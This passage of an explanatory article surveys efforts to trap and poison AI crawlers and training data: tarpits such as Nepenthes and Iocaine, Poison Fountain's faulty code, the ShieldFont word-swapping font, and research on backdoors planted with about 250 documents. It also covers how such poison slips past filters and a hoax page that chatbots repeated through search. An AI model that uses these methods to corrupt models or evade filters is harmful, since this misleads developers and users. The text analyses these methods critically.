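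Nagy's program, Iocaine, came out the same month and is named after an undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride*. It checks every request to the site, rather than waiting for a crawler to follow a hidden link, and sends anything that looks like a bot into the maze. One simple check compares the name the visitor gives with a public list of AI crawlers. Another looks for visitors that claim to be Chrome or Firefox but leave out a piece of information those browsers normally send.

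Some crawlers use real browsers and pass both checks. To catch them, Iocaine puts a marker in every address in the maze and uses it nowhere else on the site. Anyone who requests an address with the marker must have got it, directly or indirectly, from a crawler that had already been in the maze. Nagy says this defence still worked when his others failed.

He wants to protect his sites without making human visitors solve puzzles, but he also wants to make life miserable for the people who run crawlers. He has sent trapped bots a script that freezes Chrome. He believes his junk pages ruin models, and cited research that, as he recalled it, showed 200 bad pages among a million could do so. He was probably referring to an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. But the researchers wrote those documents to teach the model one response to one trigger,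 and a model can't learn anything so specific from random Markov text.

### Cloudflare's factual decoys

In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced a maze with a different purpose. The company reported in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) that AI crawlers were sending its network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of the total. Like Nagy, it had found that blocking bots alerted their operators, who then changed their methods.

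Cloudflare customers, including those on the free plan, can turn on AI Labyrinth with a single setting. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an AI scraper, it inserts hidden links to decoy pages into the site's pages. Cloudflare generated the decoys in advance, on a range of topics, using an openly available language model. It stores them, so serving one takes little work.

The decoys waste crawlers' time and help identify them. Cloudflare reasons that no person would go four links deep into such a maze, so it adds visitors that do to its list of known bots and trains its detection software on their behaviour. This helps it recognise the same crawlers on other sites.

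To poison a model, the planted text has to end up in its training data and do damage there. Poison Fountain, which supplies deliberately faulty text and code, works this way. Cloudflare, by contrast, says it bases AI Labyrinth's decoy pages on scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. If a developer trains on them anyway, the model learns something true but irrelevant to the site. AI Labyrinth is therefore a tarpit but not a form of poisoning. Its success depends on how many bots it delays or exposes. In its announcement, Cloudflare gave no figures for either and didn't explain how it checks that the AI-written pages are accurate.

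### What a trap costs each side

For his experiment, Silvers built a website for a fictional company, published a valid robots.txt file and did not limit how much crawlers could download. The site served a billion requests in five months. One page in his log was about 23 kilobytes, so a million pages of that size would use about 23 gigabytes of bandwidth.

andrewkchan.dev's *Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025* describes a hobby project that fetched 1.005 billion pages on twelve rented machines for $462, or 46 cents per million pages. The site therefore spends more than the crawler if its bandwidth costs over two cents per gigabyte. Some owners pay less than that or stay within a bandwidth allowance, but Herman, in *Messing with bots*, worried about exceeding his.

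The table applies the 46-cent rate to some of the crawlers that visited Silvers's site.

| Crawler | Pages requested in five months | Estimated cost to the crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 247.6 million | $114 |
| OpenAI (GPTBot) | 150.7 million | $69 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | $45 |
| Anthropic (ClaudeBot) | 63.1 million | $29 |
| Amazon (Amazonbot) | 41.6 million | $19 |
| Meta (ExternalAgent) | 32.6 million | $15 |

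This estimate is rough because it leaves out long-term storage and filtering, and a company that runs real browsers or pays for disguised connections spends more per page. But even at a hundred times the price, Alibaba would have spent about $11,000, very little for a company that trains large models. Silvers, meanwhile, relied on donated computing and bandwidth, and Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed his server at one point.

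Slow delivery costs the site much less. A reader of LWN (2025), a Linux news site, suggested sending about 10 bytes a second. At that speed a 23-kilobyte page takes 39 minutes, which would limit a crawler to 37 pages a day if it fetched one at a time, but crawlers fetch many at once. Each machine in the billion-page crawl could keep at least 54,000 downloads open and cost about $1.50 an hour, so holding one connection open for a year would cost the crawler's operator about 25 cents. A crawler can also give up on slow pages.

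Slow delivery also defeats attempts to poison a model, because hardly any text gets through. A fast trap delivers plenty of text but puts more load on the owner's server. When Herman served fake files of about a megabyte each, his server began to struggle. "If someone can scrape more efficiently than I can serve, then I lose," he wrote. He switched to serving random paragraphs of *Frankenstein* from the server's memory, which took almost no work.

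A fast trap can still save the owner money if the junk takes less computing to produce than the real pages, which may need database searches. During his interview, Nagy's cheap rented server was handling about 260 requests a second, 99% of them from bots in the maze. Iocaine used about a quarter of one processor core, though the software that passed requests to it used more. The trap also attracted traffic, and when bots requested junk addresses at about 4,000 a second, his sites went offline for a few hours. He recovered by cutting off any visitor that asked for a marked address, without sending it a page.

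### How crawlers get out

Endless websites are older than AI crawlers. In *IRLbot*, Lee, Leonard and colleagues described a crawler they designed in the 2000s to cope with spam sites full of branching links and with loops that faulty website software creates by accident. A developer can limit how many links deep a crawler goes, or how many pages it takes from one site, but a low limit loses good material because some genuine blog sites have millions of pages. A developer can instead set a higher limit for sites that many other sites link to. This protects the crawler from a new maze on an unknown domain, but not from one inside a popular site.

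Silvers's results suggest that several large companies either had no such limits or set them very high. Seventeen of his subdomains, the separate names under one web address, each received between 7.9 and 10.5 million requests. He thinks many bots treat each subdomain as a separate website. If so, a trap could get around a per-site limit by using more subdomains.

A crawler can also limit itself to an allow-list of domains. The billion-page crawl used a list of about a million popular ones and waited at least 70 seconds between visits to the same domain. Even so, the queues of unvisited links for a few domains grew to tens of gigabytes, and machines began to fail. Most of these domains were popular sites such as Yahoo and Wikipedia, not traps. The operator shortened the queues and set the crawler to skip the worst domains. An endless maze could probably cause the same problem, and the same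 fix would work. This might even suit the site owner, because a crawler that skips the domain also leaves the real pages alone.

A commenter on the forum Hacker News who claimed to run an AI company said Nepenthes was easy to avoid. Aaron B disputed this to 404 Media, citing several million lines in his server log. Both may be right, since a company has little reason to avoid a trap that costs it a few dollars, even if avoiding it is easy.

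### How much trap text reaches training data

A crawler's visits don't prove that anyone trained a model on what it collected. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers store, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl's public archive. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 495 different pages from a Nepenthes maze and 55 from a trap a blogger had built. They also found 4,353 pages of trap text from two sites run by Iocaine's developer.

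Developers filter web text before training on it. Zhang and colleagues ran trap pages through copies of three published filtering systems, named after the datasets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. They rebuilt the blogger's trap with their own text so they could change one feature at a time. The table shows the share of pages that got through.

| Pages | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
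| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Rebuilt blogger's trap | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, without end punctuation | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The filters mostly check a page's form. Nepenthes text passes basic checks on words and symbols because the Markov chain copies the patterns of real prose, but stricter rules later remove most of it. The Iocaine pages in this test had titles and links but no body text, so they failed early. Iocaine's users can choose the source texts and page layouts, so other versions might do better. Ending each paragraph with a full stop was enough to get most of the blogger's pages past FineWeb's filters. The last row makes the traps look more successful than they are, because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English and the filters discard other languages.

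Duplicate removal also reduces the number of trap pages. Common Crawl had saved pages from the blogger's trap 179 times, but only 55 were distinct because the trap reused its text under many addresses. Nepenthes generates new text for each address, so it lost almost no pages to duplicate removal.

Zhang and colleagues then searched FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. They found a single Nepenthes page in two portions containing more than 443 million documents. The page included the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's software had rated it 98.5% likely to be English. Trap text can therefore get into training data, but one page among so many is far too little to affect a model. Commercial developers' private datasets could contain more or less, depending on their filters.

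### Search engines, archives and honest crawlers

A trap can lead search engines to penalize its owner's site. Herman told crawlers not to index his junk pages or follow the links to them, but he still feared that Google might visit by mistake and treat his site as spam. This could lower its search ranking or cause Chrome to warn visitors away. He therefore keeps the trap on a separate site and advises people who depend on Google to send bots an ordinary refusal. Cloudflare reduces the risk by telling crawlers not to index its decoy pages and showing the links only to suspected scrapers.

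Whether a trap spares crawlers that obey robots.txt depends on its settings. In *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), the owner used robots.txt to forbid crawlers from entering, so the trap could catch only those that disobeyed. But robots.txt allowed all crawlers into the Nepenthes maze that Zhang and colleagues studied, so Common Crawl broke no rule by saving its pages. Iocaine's list of AI crawlers has a related drawback. It catches crawlers that give their real names, whether or not they obey robots.txt, which gives their operators a reason to use false names.

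Researchers with no ties to AI companies also use Common Crawl, and they get the junk pages too. So far, archives have probably lost more from blocking than from traps, because they can recognise and discard junk pages, but blocking keeps them from collecting articles at all. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access. Several large publishers had already done so because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from the archive's copies.

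## Campaigns to poison text, 2026

Filters discard much of the junk that tarpits produce. Two other projects tried to get past the filters with poison that looks normal. Poison Fountain distributes code with small faults, and ShieldFont puts wrong words in a web page's source while human readers still see the right ones.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain appeared in early January 2026. On their website, its anonymous organisers agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them told the technology news site The Register that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and that "What's left is weapons". The same person said that the members work for major US AI companies. Futurism repeated this claim, but the only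 source for it is that one unnamed person.

This aim differs from Nightshade's, which was to get developers to pay for pictures. In a long discussion started by atomic128's *Poison Fountain* on the forum Hacker News, one reader took the project for a similar bargain, in which companies that pay get the real data. Another replied that the website doesn't read like that. The organisers' statement supports the second reader, since they object to the technology itself and a licence wouldn't satisfy them.

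Website owners take part by hiding links on their pages. A crawler that follows one receives text from the project, which promises a "practically endless stream" of it and asks visitors to help by "caching and retransmitting this poisoned training data". Owners who pass the text on automatically don't see it beforehand, and one Hacker News reader warned that they could end up hosting something that its real source doesn't want to host.

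The poison is mostly code containing logic errors and other bugs. Language models learn to program from code that people have published, so the organisers hope that a model trained on faulty code will write more of it. A reader posted one sample, which calculates how large the Earth looks from a Starlink satellite. The correct formula is

θ = arcsin(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), h the satellite's altitude (552 km in the sample) and θ half the angle that the Earth takes up in the satellite's view, about 67 degrees. The sample sets R at 7,381 km and subtracts h where it should add it. An explanatory note in the same code uses yet another wrong radius, 6,470 km. Yet the code is neatly laid out, with a comment for every step, and someone skimming it could easily miss the errors.

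The project was inspired by research in which small amounts of poison were enough to affect a model, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Hacker News readers identified the research as the October 2025 backdoor experiment with 250 documents. One asked how poison that changes every time could teach a model anything as specific as a backdoor.

The objection is strong. Nightshade works because its samples all pull a model in the same direction. Poison Fountain's sample contains two different wrong values for the Earth's radius, while a vast number of other pages give the right one, so a model trained on it would probably still give the right one. The samples are all full of mistakes, so a model trained on enough of them might write slightly worse code in general, but they would probably have to make up a noticeable share of all the code in the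 training data.

### How large is the movement?

There seems to be no public count of how many websites pass on Poison Fountain's material, or of how much of it has reached anyone's training data. The most concrete figure is for a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI, which started in the same month. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article doesn't mention Poison Fountain, so the community may have little connection to it beyond a shared purpose. Following the community takes only one click, and the figure includes people who came for the jokes.

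Many of the community's posts are jokes. In June its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after a bite from Vice President JD Vance, and that Vance had died two days earlier, aged 205. For a while, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead got an AI summary saying he was. Reddit took no action against the community because, a spokesperson said, it is "clearly satire".

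Members write in the style of ordinary personal posts, which AI companies value highly as training data. A media researcher at Monash University told AdNews that the companies would put up with some poison in exchange for the grammar, vocabulary and jargon they get from Reddit. Even a false story about rabies can serve as an example of fluent English. If a company decided that the community's posts were doing harm, it could exclude that community by name from its training data.

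AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the story, which suggests that the model had learned it. It almost certainly hadn't.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 a technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his own website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes the journalist's account of the results. Less than a day later, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers at the top of Google Search and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

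Despite Schneier's title, this was not poisoned training data. A chatbot with access to the web can run a search when someone asks a question, copy text from the pages it finds into the prompt, and base its answer on that text. Engineers call this retrieval. The chance of a given answer can be written as

P(answer | question, pages; θ)

where "pages" is the text the chatbot has just fetched and θ stands for the numbers that training fixed inside the model. The journalist changed the pages. To poison the model, he would have had to change θ, and a developer does that only by training the model again, which for a base model takes weeks or months.

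The details of the story fit this explanation. Some chatbots' answers noted at first that the page might be a joke. After the journalist added "this is not satire", their answers seemed for a time to treat it more seriously, which was possible only if the chatbots were reading the current version. Less than four hours after Schneier published a blog post about the hoax, one of his readers put the question to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's answer described the page as a deliberate fake and listed Schneier's blog among the places that had covered it.

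The hot-dog page was an easy case because nobody else had written about the subject, so a search found nothing to contradict it. The rabies story is more worrying because thousands of pages showed that the president was alive. But such errors are quick to fix. DuckDuckGo's summary was right again by August without anyone having to retrain a model. An error in θ, however, lasts until the developer trains it away, and it shows up even when the chatbot doesn't search.

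The hot-dog page could still end up in training data, since a crawler may well have saved it. But crawlers have also saved the many articles about the stunt, so a future model is more likely to learn that a journalist fooled some chatbots than that he is a champion.

Misleading a search tool therefore achieves little as a protest against training. It causes the developer some embarrassment and gives a member of the public a wrong answer. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, describes another fake that Google's AI answers repeated that February, a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Wilkowski grants that such tricks expose the limits of AI systems, but doubts that they count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

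One Hacker News reader expected that Poison Fountain, too, would affect web search more than training. That seems plausible, because a coding assistant that looks up examples online could copy a faulty one the same day, without the filtering applied to training data.

### A font that changes the words

The Brazilian design studio Seneda & Abrucio made ShieldFont, a font aimed at AI training data, with Playtype, a type foundry in Copenhagen. It launched in October 2025, according to Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*, and technology sites were writing about it by August 2026. The designers told Creative Bloq, in *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*, that ShieldFont "is not an anti-AI project". They object to "the idea that publishing is the same as consenting", and because crawlers were ignoring robots.txt, they wanted the text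 itself to act as the opt-out.

A web page stores its words as characters in the HTML, the code behind the page, and the browser uses a font to draw them. Fonts can also contain substitution rules, which make the browser draw one shape in place of a certain run of characters. Designers normally use these rules for ligatures, such as an "f" and an "i" that share a stroke, but ShieldFont uses them to replace whole words. If an author writes "The knight rode his horse into battle", the software changes "horse" to "engine" in the HTML, and the font has a rule to draw "horse" wherever "engine" appears. Visitors still see the original sentence, while a crawler that copies the HTML, as most do, collects "The knight rode his engine into battle".

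The software replaces about a quarter of the words in a passage. It chooses replacements from a dictionary of about 250 groups, so that plural nouns replace plural nouns and past-tense verbs replace past-tense verbs, as TechSpot explains. This is meant to keep the sentences grammatical, because filters throw out gibberish. The results are uneven. In the sample on ShieldFont's *Live demo*, a writer's explanation of why he stopped keeping a public notebook becomes "why I beefed microwaving that, and what I crashed to do exclusively", which uses the right parts of speech but makes no sense.

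The designers tested their text on FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps web pages it rates as educational. Of the passages that originally passed, about one in ten still passed after the designers added decoy words. Separately, they found that 55.8% of altered passages no longer made the original factual claim. If the two results are independent, fewer than 6% of the passages that originally passed would enter the dataset without their original claim. According to Fstoppers, the designers write on the project's GitHub page that they "do not claim it damages the model that trains on it".

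These figures are good, though, for an author who only wants to stay out of the training data, because the filter now discards nine in ten of the passages it would otherwise have kept. ShieldFont works better as an opt-out than as a poison, and its designers describe it that way too.

Software can get round the font's word substitutions by opening the page in a browser, taking a screenshot and running optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into text. It can also read the substitution rules, because the browser has to download them with the font. The designers tried this on their own font and recovered every pair of words correctly. A site can make a font with a private set of pairs, but it still has to send that font to every visitor.

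Posch (2026), in *ShieldFont*, points out that rendering every page makes scraping significantly more expensive, which is also the designers' main hope. However, a developer could render only a few pages from each site, compare them with the HTML, and skip or treat separately any site where the two differ.

Sites choosing word pairs face a trade-off much like the one in Nightshade. If thousands of sites used the same pairs, a model's training data would repeatedly have "engine" where "horse" belongs, and the samples would reinforce one another, though a developer could reverse all the swaps with one list. Private pairs that differ from site to site take more work to reverse, but their errors don't reinforce one another.

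### Who else reads the source

Crawlers aren't the only ones that work from the HTML. The table shows what different readers get from a ShieldFont passage.

| Reader | What they get |
|---|---|
| Visitor with an ordinary browser | The original text |
| Visitor who replaces websites' fonts with their own | Decoy words |
| Screen reader, with the accessibility feature on | A notice and a button that uncovers the original |
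| Screen reader, with the feature off | Decoy words or silence |
| Translation tool or search engine | Decoy words |
| Someone who copies and pastes | Decoy words, or a notice if the site has turned that on |
| Crawler that saves the HTML | Decoy words |
| Crawler that renders the page and runs OCR | The original text |

Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, take their text from the page's code, so ShieldFont also sends the original text in locked form. When the user presses a button, the browser solves a mathematical puzzle to unlock it. This takes about two and a half seconds on a desktop computer and up to 14 seconds on a slow device, and it requires JavaScript. The designers saw no point in a harder puzzle, because a crawler would switch to OCR and only the people who need the button would wait longer. The feature is still in testing and doesn't fully meet web accessibility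 standards.

By default, the page includes a plain-English notice telling people who use screen readers, custom fonts or translators to uncover the text. A crawler can search for this notice to detect the disguise. A site can hide the notice, but visitors with custom fonts then see nonsense with no explanation.

A reader of Posch's article who has poor eyesight described this problem. He sets his browser to show text in large, plain letters, and the decoys appeared there, as well as in his dark-mode extension and his phone's reading view. People who rely on special fonts for dyslexia have the same trouble. Posch suggests using ShieldFont only on archived pages or pages that robots.txt already closes to crawlers, which would limit the damage to search rankings but would not help this reader. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) called the font clever but objected that "we shouldn't make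 the web worse to combat AI".

Sans AI, a later font from RMIT University in Melbourne, can shut out blind readers without stopping AI models. It replaces every character with a random code that only that document's copy of the font can display. This hides the text but plants nothing false, so it isn't poisoning. A blind writer tested a one-page sample in December 2026 for The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026). The screen reader reported an empty document in two programs and gave no output in a third. Claude couldn't extract the text either, but it read all nine paragraphs in seconds from an image of the page.

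### What text goes through before training

Developers of language models throw away most of what their crawlers collect. The critics on Hacker News thought Poison Fountain's organisers had badly underestimated this filtering. One wrote that the leading companies have large departments with big budgets for checking data quality, and that they train small trial models to predict whether a batch of data will help. These critics are as anonymous as the organisers, but the published filters take the same general approach.

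One early step is to remove duplicates. Software breaks each page into short runs of words and compares the sets:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This score is the number of runs that pages A and B share, divided by the number found in either. Identical pages score 1, and above some threshold the developer keeps only one copy. According to a Hacker News reader, Poison Fountain uses a language model to write new material for each request, which would defeat this step. But the organisers also ask people to store the material and send it out again, and if a hundred sites store the same file, only one copy stays in the dataset.

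Statistical filters then look for text that doesn't resemble normal writing. A critic who called Poison Fountain's output trivial to detect mentioned KL divergence, which compares how often each run of words x occurs in a page, P(x), with how often it occurs in ordinary text, Q(x):

D = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The score is near zero for normal prose and high for junk text generated by Markov chains. But the critic was probably too confident, because changing the Earth's radius from 6,371 to 7,381, or a plus to a minus, barely changes the score. The reader who posted the satellite code was making this point by asking whether anyone could spot the errors at a glance.

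Quality classifiers, such as the FineWeb-Edu filter, learn from examples what good text looks like. They score a page as a whole and don't check its facts, so a wrong number in tidy code may get through. The critics also suggested using a small language model to check whether a page makes sense. That would catch the microwaved notebook and quite possibly the subtraction in the satellite code, since the note beside the code gives the formula with a plus sign.

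Another weakness of code as a poison is that a developer can run it. With the sample's own figures, the program divides 7,381 by 6,829, gets 1.08, and stops with an error because no angle has a sine above 1. If the radius were the only mistake, the program would run without an error and give 68.5 degrees instead of 67, and a developer could detect the mistake only by checking the result against the right answer. Running all the code isn't practical either, because much of the code on the web consists of fragments that fail without other files, even if they are correct.

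Tests matter more after the base model is trained, when developers have it write programs for problems with known answers and reward the ones that work. Several critics argued that most recent progress in coding comes from this stage, which doesn't use scraped text. A model that habitually wrote minus for plus would earn fewer rewards, so training would tend to remove the habit. Nolan (2025) also reported preliminary evidence that further training on clean data weakens the effects of earlier poison.

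One supporter of the campaign replied that "any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve", meaning that strict filters also discard good data. This is true, but developers already accept large losses of data. Another reader noted that a base model needs recent data to stay up to date, so developers can't rely only on what they collected before 2026. They will have to keep checking new pages, and both sides expected poison to make that more expensive.

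But publishing the poison makes checking easier. One critic imagined AI companies thanking the organisers for free test material for improving their filters. LightShed's makers used Nightshade in much the same way.

The extra cost is also harder on smaller developers. Unlike large companies, they can't afford the checks and don't have years of older data. One Hacker News reader asked whether the campaign would strengthen the few companies that already dominate the field. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, a given amount of bad data could do more harm in the specialised systems that hospitals, banks and government agencies use than in ChatGPT, because these systems often learn from much narrower datasets with fewer security checks.

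## Whether crowds can damage a frontier model

The developer of Iocaine and the organisers of Poison Fountain were both encouraged by research in which a few hundred documents were enough to poison a language model. That research tested backdoors, but people who hope to damage a model usually have other goals, which require very different amounts of poison. They may want the model to get one subject wrong for everyone who asks, or to get worse at everything. Some would be content to make its developer spend more money, even if the model stayed intact.

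Frontier models, the most capable of their time, cost far more to train than researchers can spend on an experiment, so the evidence comes from much smaller models.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Their models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The larger models were trained on more data, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

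The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Afterwards the team had each model continue pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability that a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. Fluent text has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

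The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data, yet the same number of documents was enough to poison it. This is probably because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't change what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

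A backdoor therefore doesn't need a crowd, since a handful of people could write 250 documents. But it makes a poor protest. The poisoned models wrote gibberish only after the trigger, so customers who never type it get a working product, and the fault doesn't show up in the company's usual tests. This suits an attacker who needs the backdoor to stay hidden, but not a protester who wants customers to notice the fault. A crowd couldn't easily cause general damage with many backdoors either. It would need a separate set of documents for each phrase, and 250 might not be enough for an ordinary phrase, because it also occurs in clean text.

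### What later training removes

Companies usually train a base model further before releasing it, using examples of good answers and often reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that succeed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic versions of these stages, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German.

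Later studies found that further training doesn't always remove a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported that backdoors planted in a base model can survive later training on clean data without any loss of general ability. They survived more often in larger models, although the largest tested had only 4 billion parameters. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that backdoors that had worked every time still worked after further training on clean examples 8% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the rest.

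It is therefore unclear whether a larger model makes a backdoor more durable. Even 30 billion parameters is small compared with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. A small group might well get a backdoor into a model of that size, but none of these teams has shown the whole process, from a public web page to a finished product.

### How many dragons?

Visible damage requires changing what a model does with ordinary prompts, as Nightshade tries to do. In a small model, Nightshade worked when the poison amounted to about 2% of the clean pictures related to a subject. If the same ratio holds for a large dataset, the number of poisoned pictures that people have to post is

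N = 0.02 × s × D / (1 − f)

where D is the number of pictures in the dataset, s the share related to the subject, and f the share of poisoned pictures that the developer's filter catches.

Shan and colleagues counted captions in LAION-Aesthetic and found that 0.104% of its 600 million pictures, or 624,000, relate to "dragon". Without a filter, it would therefore take about 12,500 poisoned pictures to corrupt that word. If a filter caught 99.98% of them, the rate LightShed reported for Nightshade, people would have to post about 62 million. The table gives the same calculation for other subjects whose frequency Shan and colleagues measured.

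| Subject | Related pictures | Poison needed without a filter | Poison needed with a 99.98% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 | 7.2 million |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,320 | 21.6 million |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 | 62.4 million |
| Face | 5.1 million | 102,000 | 510 million |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 393,600 | 2.0 billion |

If every artist contributed ten dragon pictures, about 1,250 artists could corrupt "dragon" in the unfiltered dataset. A campaign could plausibly recruit that many. With the filter, it would need more than six million artists.

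This calculation is only an illustration, and most of its assumptions favour the artists. It applies the 2% figure, which comes from a model trained on a million pictures, to a dataset 600 times larger. It also assumes that the developer collects every poisoned picture, keeps the word "dragon" in the caption and uses an encoder that the perturbation misleads, and that all the artists shift their dragons towards the same thing. But if large image models learn from fewer examples, as large language models do, less than 2% might be enough.

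The number of dragons needed depends most on the filter. If it caught 99% instead of 99.98%, the number would fall from 62 million to 1.2 million, and at 90% it would fall to 125,000. A filter might perform that badly against a tool it had not been trained on.

Text can also change a model's ordinary answers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included short texts praising one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the chosen company 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the data, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

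Most of this bias disappeared when the team trained the model to follow instructions. The more heavily poisoned version then preferred the chosen company 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the clean version. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, about 40% of the effect remained. Greater size therefore helped the developer here, but it helped the attacker in the study by Hu and colleagues. That study planted a response to a trigger, while this one planted a general preference. Instruction training gives a model many ordinary questions to answer but no examples of the trigger.

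### Why agreement matters more than numbers

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues worked out how a group's influence on a model depends on its size. In their theory, a company trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on data from many people. A share α of those people agree to change their data in the same way to try to make the classifier give a chosen answer whenever an item carries a chosen signal. For example, freelancers might add an unusual character to their résumés so that a job platform's software credits them with a particular skill.

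The group's success rate S is the share of items carrying the signal that get the chosen answer. If members can change both the item and its label, the success rate is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · Δ · ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

ξ is an upper limit on how often the signal occurs in everyone else's data. Δ measures how strongly that data favours some other answer when the signal is present, up to a maximum of 1. ε measures how far the company's classifier is from the best possible one.

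One person among millions has a tiny α, which makes (1 − α)/α enormous, so the formula guarantees that person nothing. The smallest share of people that can reach a target success rate S* is called the critical mass, and it is at most

α* ≤ Δξ / (1 − S* − ε/(1 − ε) + Δξ)

Suppose the classifier is perfect (ε = 0), Δ is 1 and the group wants to succeed 90% of the time. If the group's signal occurs in 1% of other people's data, a group of about 9% of contributors is large enough. If the group agrees on a rarer signal that occurs in 0.01% of that data, about 0.1% of contributors is enough.

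Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training more than 2,000 models. The group achieved almost perfect success by altering fewer than 100 résumés when it could change the skill labels as well as the text. It needed a few hundred if it could change only the text. The signal's position in the résumé hardly mattered, as long as nobody else used the same signal.

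The theory also helps explain why a backdoor takes so much less poison than a corrupted concept. A made-up trigger has a ξ close to zero, while "dragon" appears in a fixed share of captions, so the number of poisoned dragon pictures has to grow with the dataset. However, the formula gives a group size that is sufficient, and far fewer pictures may be enough. For "dragon" it gives about 1% of the dataset, or six million pictures, compared with 12,500 at Nightshade's 2%. Nightshade probably needs fewer because its makers designed each sample to have an unusually strong influence, and because the theory describes classifiers rather than image generators.

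Members also have to carry out the plan correctly. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, extended the formula to cover people who do something different, whether by mistake or because they belong to another group. For a perfect classifier it becomes

S ≥ 1 − (α₂ / α₁) · q · Δ₂ − ((1 − α₁ − α₂) / α₁) · ξ · Δ

where α₁ is the share of people who follow the plan and α₂ the share who deviate from it. q is how often the deviating data contains the signal, and Δ₂ is how strongly it favours another answer. Suppose half of the artists in a campaign make "dragon" produce handbags and the other half make it produce tractors. Then α₂/α₁, q and Δ₂ are all 1, and the guarantee disappears however many artists join. Artists who only want the dragons to come out wrong might still get their wish, but poison that pulls in different directions partly cancels out.

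Karan and colleagues then repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group of 0.25% of the population in which one in ten members made a mistake did better than a group of 0.5% in which four in ten did. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.30% of the population against 0.225%), so the mistakes must have done harm beyond the loss of those members' help.

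Separate campaigns can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group succeeded nearly every time on its own, but its success rate dropped to almost 25% when another group was active. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derived limits that each group can calculate even if it knows only part of what the others are doing. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) is more encouraging for protesters because one of its results implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action.

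Campaigns against AI training have little of this coordination so far. Nightshade's users choose their own tags, Poison Fountain's samples contain unrelated errors, and the Reddit community makes up whatever jokes it likes.

### Making the whole model worse

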